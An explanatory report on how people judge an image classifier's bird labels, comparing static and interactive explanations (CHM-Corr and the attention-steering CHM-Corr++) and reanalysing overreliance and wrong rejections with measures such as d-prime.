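# Human steering of AI attention and the wrong rejection of correct predictions

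## The two errors of a person who checks an AI's predictions

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. Suppose one is given a photograph of a Cardinal, a red North American songbird, and labels it "Summer Tanager", which is another red songbird. A person sees the photograph, the label and some evidence for the label, and has to decide whether the label is correct. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* to introduce an experiment on what this report calls the accept-or-reject task, in which a person answers yes or no to one AI label for one input. The person judges the original prediction, which is the label the model gave before the user interacted with it.

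People check predictions because classifiers make mistakes. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make a model's output intelligible to its users, have built many displays to help people do this. Most are static explanations, which users can view but not change. A smaller group of tools lets users intervene, for instance by pointing the model at a different part of the picture and seeing whether the label changes. The hope is that users who can probe a model will catch more of its mistakes, but they might also start rejecting correct predictions.

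That makes two possible errors, and the accept-or-reject task has four outcomes in all.

| | The AI's label is right | The AI's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, such as agreeing that a Cardinal is a Summer Tanager. Under-reliance means failing to use correct AI advice. In the accept-or-reject task, the only form of under-reliance is the wrong rejection, where the model correctly identifies a Cardinal and the person rejects the prediction. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when a person follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

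A person can correctly reject a prediction without knowing the right answer. Someone who rejects an incorrect prediction of "Summer Tanager" because they think the bird looks like a parrot gets full credit, since they don't have to name the species.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Researchers usually report how often people in such an experiment judged correctly, but very different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, asked lay people online to judge bird labels from several classifiers. One group judged labels from ResNet-50, a standard neural network, and saw only the label and a confidence score. Another group judged labels from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a photograph by finding the most similar ones in its training data, and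 saw up to five of those similar photographs as well. The first group was right 65.50% of the time and the second 64.75%.

On that evidence the two groups look interchangeable. But the ResNet-50 group rejected 41.22% of the wrong labels, and the nearest-neighbour group only 33.22%. Half the labels in the study were right, so the other error follows by arithmetic: the ResNet-50 group wrongly rejected about 10% of the right labels and the nearest-neighbour group about 4%. One group made more than twice as many wrong rejections as the other, and their overall scores differ by less than a point. (The groups also judged different photographs, so the similar pictures on the screen may not account for the whole difference.)

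A sample with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions is a balanced test set, and most of the image studies use one. If *a* is the share of right labels that people accept and *r* the share of wrong labels that they reject, accuracy on a balanced set is

accuracy = (*a* + *r*) / 2.

If a tool makes people reject ten more labels in every hundred, right and wrong alike, *r* rises by ten points, *a* falls by ten, and accuracy on a balanced set stays the same. This is useful because accuracy doesn't rise when people only become more suspicious. On an unbalanced set, the same change would move accuracy even though people were no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

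A balanced set also gives a sensible baseline. ResNet-50 labels 85.83% of the bird test photographs correctly, so a person could score 85.83% on a natural sample by accepting every label without looking, but only 50% on a balanced set. A natural sample would also contain few wrong labels. A session of 30 photographs, the length that the 2022 study used, would include about four, too few to measure anyone's ability to spot errors. The drawback of balance is that both errors count equally, though in real use correct predictions usually far outnumber wrong ones.

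### The birds

The photographs in most of these studies come from CUB-200, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011. It holds 11,788 pictures of 200 species, or about 59 per species. According to Caltech, which hosts the dataset, each picture comes with a bounding box, the locations of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes. Caltech also warns that some of the pictures overlap with ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs of everyday things, so a network trained on ImageNet may already have seen some of the test pictures. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe the dataset as challenging, by which they meant challenging for machines.

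Checking a prediction is harder still for lay people. Most adults can tell apart familiar things such as a hen and a toaster, which is roughly what ImageNet requires. But CUB-200 includes Chipping, Clay-colored, Vesper and Savannah Sparrows, and someone who has never told these birds apart does not know which marks to look for or whether a photograph shows them. The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues ran the same task on both datasets. With ResNet-50, people judged 81.56% of the ImageNet labels correctly and 65.50% of the bird labels, even though they saw six sample pictures of each species and only three of each ImageNet category.

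This makes the birds a good test of a display or tool, because a novice has little else to go on, but a poor stand-in for work in which the checker is an expert.

### Recording the person's own judgment first

When a person accepts a label in the accept-or-reject task, an observer cannot tell whether the AI persuaded them or they already thought the label was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this with a procedure from older research on human advisers. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again.

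Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues keep only the four in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. In the other four, if the final answer also matches, we can't tell who relied on whom, and if the person switches to a different answer, it is doubtful that "reliance" is the right word.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
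|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance (incorrect self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance (incorrect AI reliance) |

Two ratios summarise them:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

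Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some AI errors follow no pattern people could detect. For reliance to count as appropriate overall, they separately require that the person with the AI do better than either would alone.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR 71.87%. The researchers take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That reading looks doubtful, because when the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 29.59% of the time if it was right and 28.13% of the time if it was wrong. They could hardly tell right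 advice from wrong, and mostly kept their first answer.

A second group saw the text with the words that had driven the AI's answer highlighted. Their RAIR was 38.87% and their RSR 69.45%, so the gap between the rates of good and bad switches widened from about one and a half points to about eight. This is some evidence that they were better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. However, the rise in RAIR only just reached the conventional threshold for significance (*p* = 0.05), and accuracy with the AI did not differ significantly from accuracy without it.

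Suppose two people accept "Summer Tanager" for the Cardinal. One thought it was a Cardinal until they saw the AI's prediction, while the other would have chosen "Summer Tanager" without the AI. The accept-or-reject task records the same error for both, and only a judgment made before seeing the prediction would show that the AI caused the first person's error. Wrong rejections are ambiguous in the same way. A person may reject a correct label because they are sticking with their own wrong guess, or because something on the screen made them doubt a label they had been inclined to believe.

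However, the stricter measure misses some wrong rejections that tools for user intervention might provoke. For example, someone might first think "Cardinal", see the AI agree, and then wrongly reject the label after using the tool. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave this person out because the first answer matched the advice. Novices would also rarely identify the right one of 200 species unaided, so there would be almost no cases from which to calculate RSR. The cruder task is probably the only workable one for lay people identifying birds.

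### How researchers measure reliance now

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer, as in the accept-or-reject task. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and the remaining two used a scheme that keeps all eight combinations and sorts them by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. In 20 of the 22, people answered before and after the advice, so the two-step procedure is now standard in this literature, though not in the image studies. Twenty also used novices as participants.

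Researchers agree less on which measures to report. Sixteen of the experiments reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported under-reliance. When an experiment measures only overreliance, any tool that makes people reject more predictions can look good.

A tool can also have the reverse effect and make people follow the AI more, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that listed features, meaning that people took more of the good advice. They also led to a lower RSR than no explanation at all, meaning that people gave up more of their own correct answers. The confidence intervals are wide (0.3 to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR), so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

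*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people had learned to tell them apart.

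Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have somewhat neglected under-reliance on AI in favour of overreliance, and have seldom studied people who can change or contest the AI's output. Both gaps are relevant to tools that let people intervene.

### Ways to intervene

An interactive explanation is a display that lets the user change the inputs and see how the model's answer changes. One kind uses attention steering, in which the user chooses which parts of an image the model may use for a single decision. The software divides the image into squares called patches, usually in a 7-by-7 grid, and the user clicks on the ones that matter. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the classifier returns "Summer Tanager" when it uses only patches of the bird's body. When the user adds the beak, the label changes to "Cardinal". The user must still accept or reject the original prediction, "Summer Tanager",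 but now sees a rival answer. In this case the change correctly suggests rejecting the original prediction, but a label change could also lead a user to reject a correct one.

Other tools show the rival labels from the start, so a person sees the evidence for Cardinal next to the evidence for Summer Tanager. Still others let the user correct the features the model has detected. These tools use a concept bottleneck model, which first detects named features, such as beak shape or wing colour, and then predicts the label from those features alone. A user who sees that the model has the wrong beak shape can correct it and get a new label.

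All of this concerns one decision about one picture, and the model stays the same afterwards. Earlier work mostly used human corrections to retrain the model. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRADIA, a method that fine-tunes a classifier on attention maps that people have corrected, for example where a model meant to recognise a person's gender had focused on a bicycle. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into an interactive tool, DeepFuse. Twelve experienced engineers used it to mark where a gender classifier should focus and then retrained the classifier.

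Retraining succeeds if the next version of the model is more accurate or attends to more sensible parts of the input. Steering the model's attention during a single decision does not change whether the original prediction is correct, so any benefit has to come from the person judging that prediction better.

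## A bird classifier that compares image patches, and how people judged its answers

The classifier in the Cardinal example is CHM-Corr, which Nguyen and colleagues built for their 2022 study. People in that study could see which patches it had used but could not change them. Later research tested it with users who could choose the patches.

CHM-Corr labels a photograph by comparing patches of it with patches of labelled photographs. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole pictures, which can cause errors when the background is distinctive. In one example from the 2022 study, the nearest-neighbour classifier labelled an ibex against a cloudy blue sky "parachute", because the picture resembled photographs of parachutes. CHM-Corr mostly matched patches of the animal and labelled it correctly.

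For a bird photograph, it works in five steps:

1. A neural network (ResNet-50) turns the photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers. The software compares this list with the lists for all 5,994 training photographs and keeps the 50 most similar ones as candidates.
2. It divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of 49 patches. For each patch, a second network, called Convolutional Hough Matching or CHM, finds the corresponding patch in each candidate. Ideally it pairs a beak with a beak.
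3. It measures how similar each of the 49 patches is to the candidate as a whole. The results form a heatmap of important areas, and the software drops every patch that scores below 0.55.
4. It measures how similar each remaining patch is to its partner in the candidate, and adds up the five highest values.
5. It re-ranks the 50 candidates by this sum and takes the top 20. The commonest species among those 20 is the label.

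The measure of similarity is the cosine, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other and falls as they diverge. If *q*ᵢ is a patch of the photograph and *g*ᵢ its partner in candidate *G*, then

score(*G*) = the sum of the five largest values of cos(*q*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ) among the patches that passed step 3.

The confidence score is the share of the top 20 that belongs to the winning species. If 14 of them are Cardinals, the label is "Cardinal" with 70% confidence.

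Step 1 limits which labels the later steps can produce. If none of the 50 candidates is a Cardinal, comparing patches cannot produce the label "Cardinal", whoever chooses the patches.

CHM-Corr labels 83.27% of the CUB-200 test photographs correctly, about two and a half percentage points below ResNet-50. It does better on some unusual pictures. When the researchers added a small sticker designed to make classifiers answer "toaster", CHM-Corr was right 59.86% of the time and ResNet-50 55.04%. Re-ranking makes CHM-Corr much slower, taking about seven seconds per bird, whereas ResNet-50 labels a thousand birds in about nine seconds.

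People in the 2022 study first saw sample pictures of the predicted species. They then saw the photograph, the label, the confidence score and up to five of the top-ranked training pictures, with boxes around the patches that had counted towards the ranking. They answered yes or no to a question such as "Is this junco?" The training pictures they saw all came from the predicted species, so they saw no evidence for any other species. Later tools do show such evidence.

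### Whether a chosen region helps the model

A person could take over at step 3 by picking the patches that count. If people know better than the heatmap which parts of a bird matter, their choices should make the classifier more accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with knowledge from bird identification guides. They built a variant, CHM-Corr+, that always uses the patches containing five of the body parts marked in CUB-200, such as the beak, the tail and the right wing. It labelled about 81.5% of the 5,794 test photographs correctly, against 83.27% for CHM-Corr with its own patches, a difference of about 100 photographs. Accuracy rose to 82.34% with ten body parts and 82.27% with 15, but was still below CHM-Corr's.

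The researchers take this as strong evidence that the automatic patches are more important than the expert-defined ones. That holds for this algorithm, but the comparison is weaker evidence about human judgment. CHM-Corr can pick a different five patches for each candidate from all those that pass the threshold, while CHM-Corr+ has to use the same body parts each time and has fewer than five if a foot or wing isn't visible. A person looking at a particular bird could choose whatever is visible and distinctive.

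The choice of patches does affect the software's accuracy. The 2022 study included a related classifier, EMD-Corr, which also ranks candidates by five pairs of patches but finds the pairs differently. When the researchers weighted all patches equally, its accuracy on birds fell from 84.98% to 79.72%.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much a classifier could gain from seeing the best region of a photograph. They cropped each ImageNet photograph in 324 ways, using 36 levels of zoom at nine positions, and counted it as solved if at least one crop got the right label. By this measure, ResNet-50 went from 75.75% to 96.78%. Some of that gain is luck, since 324 different guesses among 1,000 categories would include the right one 32.4% of the time. But with only the 36 most useful crops, where guessing would succeed 3.6% of the time, ResNet-50 still reached 94.46%.

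These figures are upper bounds, because picking the successful crop out of 324 requires knowing the right label, and a person checking a prediction doesn't know it. They would also see the wrong labels that other crops produce.

Sometimes a simple rule is enough to find a good region, without help from a person. Taesiri and colleagues found that in two datasets of difficult pictures, the most useful region is usually the centre. In one of these, ImageNet-A, enlarging the middle of each picture raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. So if people's choices make a classifier more accurate, a useful check is whether zooming in on the centre would have done the same.

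In recent tests, vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, were also much more accurate when shown the correct region. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, gave three such models 191 questions about small details. The models answered 48–59% correctly when they saw each picture with a seventeenth of its original pixels, and 91–95% when the researchers added an enlarged crop of the right region.

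Enlarging a region rarely helps unless it is the right one. Among the failures that a correct crop could fix, enlarging the correct region from the blurry version the model had already seen fixed 47–73%, while enlarging a random region in the same way fixed 1–3%. (These figures include two further sets of questions.) The correct regions came from the benchmark's own record of where the answer is. When the models had to find the region themselves in the shrunken picture, their boxes covered its centre for only 19–62% of questions. The results with the benchmark's regions are therefore an upper bound on what steering could do for the model, and no user has achieved them.

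Other experiments replaced ground truth with a region that someone or something had to find:

- *Look Where It Counts* (2026) selected crops by how sharply the model favoured one answer. This raised accuracy from about 70% to 85%, while central and random crops made almost no difference.
- Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, let commercial models name the region they needed before zooming in. On Google's Gemini this matched or beat cutting the whole photograph into tiles, and on Anthropic's Claude it came within 2.5 points. Tiling itself had added 11.1 to 14.5 points.
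- *GazeVLM* (2025) chose regions by gaze. For the same amount of visual data, this beat shrinking the whole picture by 8.49 to 15.32 points across three models.

The gaze result is the closest of these results to human steering, and it suggests that people's attention can help a model. But current models can find many useful regions without help.

Zooming in can also make answers worse. *LookWise* (2026) warns that forced cropping can mislead a model on simple pictures, and Ge and colleagues found that even a correct crop turned between 3 and 53 right answers wrong, depending on the model, benchmark and resolution. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), however, found that automatic cropping improved answers about small details without hurting answers about larger things.

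Most of these questions are hard because the relevant object is small. Identifying birds adds another difficulty. Even when a tern is clearly visible, a model may fail to identify the mark that distinguishes it from another species of tern. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that all the models tested on CUB-200, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, became less accurate as the categories narrowed and had difficulty with closely related species.

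All of these experiments score the model's answer, not a person's judgment of it.

### Attention maps that users could not change

Before CHM-Corr, the usual way to show which parts of a picture counted for a classifier's label was an attention map, a heatmap laid over the picture. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested whether such maps help people judge labels. They recruited 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning experts. The lay people judged either everyday ImageNet pictures or photographs of 120 dog breeds, all labelled by the classifier ResNet-34.

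Everyone saw the photograph, the label and a confidence score. Some groups also saw an attention map made by one of two methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Another group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted category. Each group had at least 30 people.

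These are the results for ordinary dog photographs, half of them with a right label:

| What lay users saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| GradCAM map | 77.85% | 39.47% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 79.03% | 32.48% |
| Map of the main object | 71.17% | 46.18% |
| Three similar pictures | 79.56% | 33.01% |

People who saw either of the two attention maps made fewer wrong rejections than people who saw only the label, but they also caught fewer mistakes. People who saw the map of the main object caught more mistakes but made more wrong rejections. Average accuracy stayed between 55.72% and 58.91%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The displays changed how readily people accepted a label, but there is little sign that they helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

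On ImageNet, the three similar pictures did raise acceptance of right labels, from 85.62% to 89.28%, and rejection of wrong ones, from 60.80% to 63.33%. GradCAM again raised acceptance of right labels (to 89.14%) and slightly lowered rejection of wrong ones (to 59.38%), likely because the maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was correct. How accurately a map located the object also correlated only weakly (at most 0.22) with how well people judged the label.

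The paper reports that visual explanations lowered people's accuracy on dogs, and its overall scores show this for two of the displays. People who saw only the label scored 61.71%, against 57.20% with three similar pictures and 56.67% with Extremal Perturbation. But a third of the pictures in the full test were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. About two labels in three were therefore wrong, which favours people who reject many labels. On the ordinary photographs alone, the group with similar pictures scored only 1.6 points lower than the label-only group.

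Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how each group would do on a natural set of dog photographs, where most labels are right. The group with similar pictures did best in this estimate, at 82.88%, although it had been among the worst on the full test. The difference comes largely from the share of labels that were wrong.

The 11 experts judged ImageNet pictures. The six who saw similar pictures were right 76.67% of the time, compared with 68.00% for the five who saw GradCAM maps. This is consistent with the results for lay users, but the groups were so small that one or two people could account for much of the gap.

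### How people judged CHM-Corr's labels

CHM-Corr combines both kinds of display by showing similar pictures and marking the areas that mattered. The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues compared it with five alternatives. About 60 lay people used each display on each dataset. For every display, the researchers sampled 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions.

Two of the alternatives make the comparison especially useful. They show the training pictures that CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr selected, but hide the boxes around the matching patches. The paper gives the accuracy *A* and the overall rejection rate *R* for these groups. Because half the labels were right, the two separate rates follow:

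right labels accepted = *A* − *R* + 50%

wrong labels rejected = *A* + *R* − 50%

The results for birds are below. Figures with one decimal place come from this calculation.

| What users saw | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 65.50% | 89.87% | 41.22% |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 64.75% | 96.3% | 33.22% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.12% | 92.9% | 35.4% |
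| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 67.64% | 84.94% | 50.3% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.72% | 92.7% | 38.8% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 69.72% | 85.99% | 53.45% |

People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes were the most accurate, and they rejected more than half of the wrong labels. They also rejected about 14% of the correct labels, compared with about 10% for people who saw no explanation.

However, the two groups judged predictions from different classifiers, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the display alone. Comparing CHM-Corr with and without boxes avoids this problem, since the classifier and the method of choosing the training pictures are the same. Showing the boxes raised correct rejections by nearly 15 points and wrong rejections by nearly 7 points, almost doubling the latter.

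The boxes may have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, or only made them readier to reject. Accuracy rose by four points, so more of the extra rejections fell on wrong labels than on right ones. But a greater readiness to reject could produce that rise by itself. Suppose people doubt every label to some degree, doubt wrong labels more on average, and reject a label when their doubt passes a threshold. Without the boxes, people accepted 77% of the labels even though only half were right, so their threshold was probably too high for this test. Lowering it would add more rejections of wrong labels than of right ones, even if people had learned nothing about birds from the boxes.

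Psychologists have a standard way to separate the ability from the threshold, called *d*′ ("d-prime"). If *r* is the share of wrong labels that people reject and *a* the share of right labels that they accept, then

*d*′ = *z*(*r*) − *z*(1 − *a*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that people are better at telling right labels from wrong ones, wherever they set their threshold. With the rates in the table, *d*′ is 1.17 for CHM-Corr with boxes and 1.17 without them. For EMD-Corr it is 1.04 with boxes and 1.09 without.

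This calculation is rough because it assumes that doubt about right and wrong labels follows two normal curves of equal width, and it uses group averages instead of each person's answers. Still, the whole gain in accuracy could have come from people being more willing to reject labels.

The same five species pairs fooled the most people with and without CHM-Corr's boxes. When the classifier labelled a Great Grey Shrike "Loggerhead Shrike", 20 people who saw the boxes and 19 who didn't failed to reject the label. When it labelled a California Gull "Western Gull", 15 people in each group failed to reject it.

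Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected more labels because some boxes marked background or other uninformative patches. If so, people were reacting to matching that looked unreliable, which could make them doubt a correct label as easily as an incorrect one. The researchers also noticed that when most users rejected a correct label, something in the picture often hid a distinctive feature of the bird, such as the stripes on a Field Sparrow's belly.

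They also offer a more favourable explanation. Plain nearest neighbours tend to look like the photograph as a whole, even when the label is wrong. CHM-Corr selects more varied pictures, which can reveal a mismatch. In one example, both classifiers labelled a phoebe (genus *Sayornis*) "Olive-sided Flycatcher". All four people who saw the nearest neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's display rejected it. But variety can't explain the effect of the boxes, because people who saw CHM-Corr's pictures without the boxes rejected far fewer labels.

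On ImageNet, people with no explanation did best, at 81.56%, while the groups with explanations scored between 75.76% and 78.87%. Here too, this may be because ResNet-50's mistakes were easier to see. Showing the boxes made no significant difference. In one case, though, ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both mislabelled a tow truck as "cab". Everyone who saw only the label rejected it, but half of those who saw EMD-Corr's similar pictures accepted it.

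The researchers also calculated what would happen if the software accepted its most confident labels automatically and people judged only the rest. For CHM-Corr on birds, accuracy would rise from 85.48% for the classifier alone to 86.25%. Across the four classifiers, this arrangement would add an average of 2.11 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.02 on birds.

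## An experiment in which users chose where the classifier looked

The bird classifier CHM-Corr normally picks the patches it compares. For their 2024 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues built an interface, CHM-Corr++, that lets the user pick them instead.

The interface opens with CHM-Corr's usual display. The user clicks on the patches the classifier should use and submits the selection. The software re-ranks the 50 candidate photographs using those patches and displays the resulting answer with new training pictures beside it. The answer may or may not change, and the user can then try another selection.

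However often the label changes, the user still has to judge the original prediction.

There were two reasons to expect this to help. CHM-Corr sometimes relies on background, or on patches that look similar in several species, and a person might choose better ones. Users could also try different selections to find out things a static explanation doesn't show, such as whether the label would stay the same if the model looked at the beak.

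### How a new selection changes the label

Suppose the software compares a photograph with only two training pictures, one of a Cardinal and one of a Summer Tanager. For each picture, it adds up the similarities of the patches the user selected, then predicts the species with the higher total.

| Patch | Similarity to the Cardinal | Similarity to the Summer Tanager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
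| Breast | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| Wing | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Beak | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

With only the breast and wing selected, the Cardinal scores 1.58 and the Summer Tanager 1.68, so the label is "Summer Tanager". When the user adds the beak, the Cardinal's score rises to 2.48 and the Summer Tanager's to 2.28, and the label changes to "Cardinal". Both birds are red, so the breast and wing barely separate them, and the beak's distinctive shape outweighs those two patches.

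If *c*ᵢ is the similarity of patch *i* to the Cardinal and *t*ᵢ its similarity to the Summer Tanager, the toy software answers "Cardinal" whenever

the sum of (*c*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ) over the selected patches > 0.

The same arithmetic can replace a right label with a wrong one. Suppose the photograph shows a Summer Tanager, which leads by 0.10 on the breast and the wing as before. This time a leaf covers part of the beak, and the visible part matches the Cardinal's beak better, by 0.15. A user who sensibly adds the beak gets "Cardinal", by a margin of 0.05. In both cases the user sees "Summer Tanager" change to "Cardinal" after adding the beak.

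Labels change most easily on photographs where two species were originally almost tied, because one patch can overturn a lead of 0.10 but hardly a lead of 1.00.

In the real software, a new selection changes the label by replacing pictures of one species in the top 20 with pictures of another.

### The participants and their results

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 18 people, most of them master's and doctoral students in machine learning. The interface was complicated, so they wanted to pilot it with people who already knew about classifiers and explanations. They drew 600 test photographs from CUB-200, 300 that CHM-Corr had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled incorrectly.

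Participants completed 70 sessions of 20 decisions each. In 28 sessions (560 decisions), they saw only CHM-Corr's static explanation. In the other 42 (840 decisions), they could also steer the classifier's attention. They did so 1.93 times per photograph on average, so they typically saw about three predictions, including the original.

| | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
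| Overall accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |

On average, being able to steer the classifier's attention didn't make people noticeably better at judging its labels or more likely to reject them. People who could steer rejected 13.21% of the right labels, compared with 14.79% for people who couldn't, and they caught slightly fewer mistakes. Their *d*′, a measure of how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, was 1.35 with the interactive explanation, compared with 1.30 for people given the static one.

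With much the same static display, these participants scored about three points higher than the lay people in the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, even though knowing about machine learning doesn't teach people to identify sparrows. They did better mainly because they rejected more of the wrong labels. The true gap may be larger, because Nguyen and colleagues excluded participants who scored 55% or less.

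### Why no significant difference doesn't mean no effect

A *t*-test on the overall accuracies gave *p* = 0.749. If the two displays were equally useful, a gap of at least 0.89 points would turn up by chance about three times in four. This doesn't show that the displays are equally useful, because we would also need to know which differences the data can rule out.

Nguyen and colleagues report how much accuracy varied between submissions, with standard deviations of 12.36 points for the static display and 10.42 for the interactive one. From these we can calculate an approximate 95% interval:

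standard error = √(12.36² / 28 + 10.42² / 42) ≈ 2.84 points

interval = 0.89 ± 1.96 × 2.84 ≈ −4.7 to +6.5 points.

The results are therefore compatible with the tool lowering accuracy by almost 5 points or raising it by more than 6. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the 4 points that CHM-Corr's boxes added in the 2022 study. With this standard error, the true difference would have to be about 8 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

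Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 70 submissions as if they came from 70 people. Only 18 people made them, nearly four each on average, and someone who is good at identifying birds will tend to do well in every session. The published *t*-test appears to treat the submissions the same way, since doing so reproduces its result almost exactly.

How much this matters depends on who used which display, which the paper doesn't report. If each person used only one display and completed four sessions, with scores that correlated at 0.3 between sessions, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, and the interval would widen to about −7 to +8.5 points. If the same people used both displays, differences in skill would partly cancel out, and the interval could be narrower.

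In one version of the abstract, Nguyen and colleagues write that the interactive approach "does not improve user accuracy". In the version published with the proceedings, they write more cautiously that they found no statistically significant improvement, which is the wording the numbers support.

### What users did when the label changed

The averages hide large differences between decisions. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the interactive decisions by whether the original prediction was right and by what happened to the label when the user steered. Here are their results, expressed as the share of decisions in which users rejected the original prediction:

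| Original prediction | Label after steering | Users rejected the original |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 9.20% |
| Right | Changed | 24.79% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed, but never to the right label | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label at least once | 65.43% |

Users accepted a correct original label 90.80% of the time when it stayed the same and 75.21% of the time when it changed, a rise of 15.6 points in wrong rejections. When the original label was wrong, correct rejections were 9.6 or 12.9 points higher after a label change, depending on whether the correct species ever appeared. Users therefore rejected the original label more often after a change whether it was right or wrong, and the increase was at least as large when it was right.

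Whether the new label was correct also made little difference. Users rejected the wrong original label 3.3 percentage points more often when steering produced the right species than when it produced only other wrong species. A gap that small could easily be chance, because the three groups together contained at most 397 decisions.

We can recover some of the counts behind these percentages. Users made 443 interactive decisions about correct labels, and the published figures fit only one split, in which the label stayed the same in 326 decisions and changed in 117. Users wrongly rejected 30 labels in the first group and 29 in the second, so about half of the wrong rejections came from the quarter of decisions in which the label had changed.

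The overall rejection rate implies that the label changed in roughly 53% to 72% of decisions when the original prediction was wrong, compared with 26% when it was right. A label change was therefore some evidence against the original prediction, but how much weight it deserves depends on how often the AI's original predictions are right.

It would be easy to conclude that label changes cause wrong rejections, but the figures can't establish that, for two reasons.

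Because users chose the patches, someone who already doubted a label may have kept trying patches until the label changed. The doubt would then have come before the change, and the person might have rejected the label anyway.

The second is that some photographs are harder than others. As in the toy example, a label flips most easily when two species are nearly tied. This will often happen when the bird is turned away or half hidden, or when the two species look alike, and people would be unsure about those photographs with any display.

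Suppose steering had no effect on users' judgment. They would still accept most of the easy labels, say 91%, and fewer of the ambiguous ones, say 75%. The software would keep its label on the easy photographs and change it on many of the ambiguous ones, so the results would look just like those in the table. Average acceptance would be about 87%, close to the average with the static explanation.

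Steering may instead affect people in both directions. It may reassure them when the label stays the same and make them doubt the prediction when the label changes. If these effects cancel out, the averages would again be almost the same as for the static display, even though the tool would prevent some wrong rejections and cause others.

The data Nguyen and colleagues have released could help distinguish these accounts by showing how static users judged the photographs whose labels changed for interactive users. If static users also accepted only about 75% of the correct predictions for those photographs, the difficulty of the photographs would explain the pattern. The comparison would be coarse because there are only 560 static decisions, less than one per photograph. A better experiment would pick the patches at random instead of letting users pick them, then compare people who happened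 to see a change with people who didn't, for the same bird.

### A bunting, a hummingbird and a sparrow

The paper's supplement includes pictures of individual cases. In the one where choosing patches helped the user, CHM-Corr wrongly labels a bird "Indigo Bunting". After the user selects other patches, the label changes to the correct one, "Lazuli Bunting", and the new training pictures resemble the bird more closely. This encourages the user to reject the original label.

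In the harmful case, CHM-Corr correctly labels a bird "Rufous Hummingbird". The user's selection changes the label to "Anna Hummingbird", which makes the user more likely to reject the original label.

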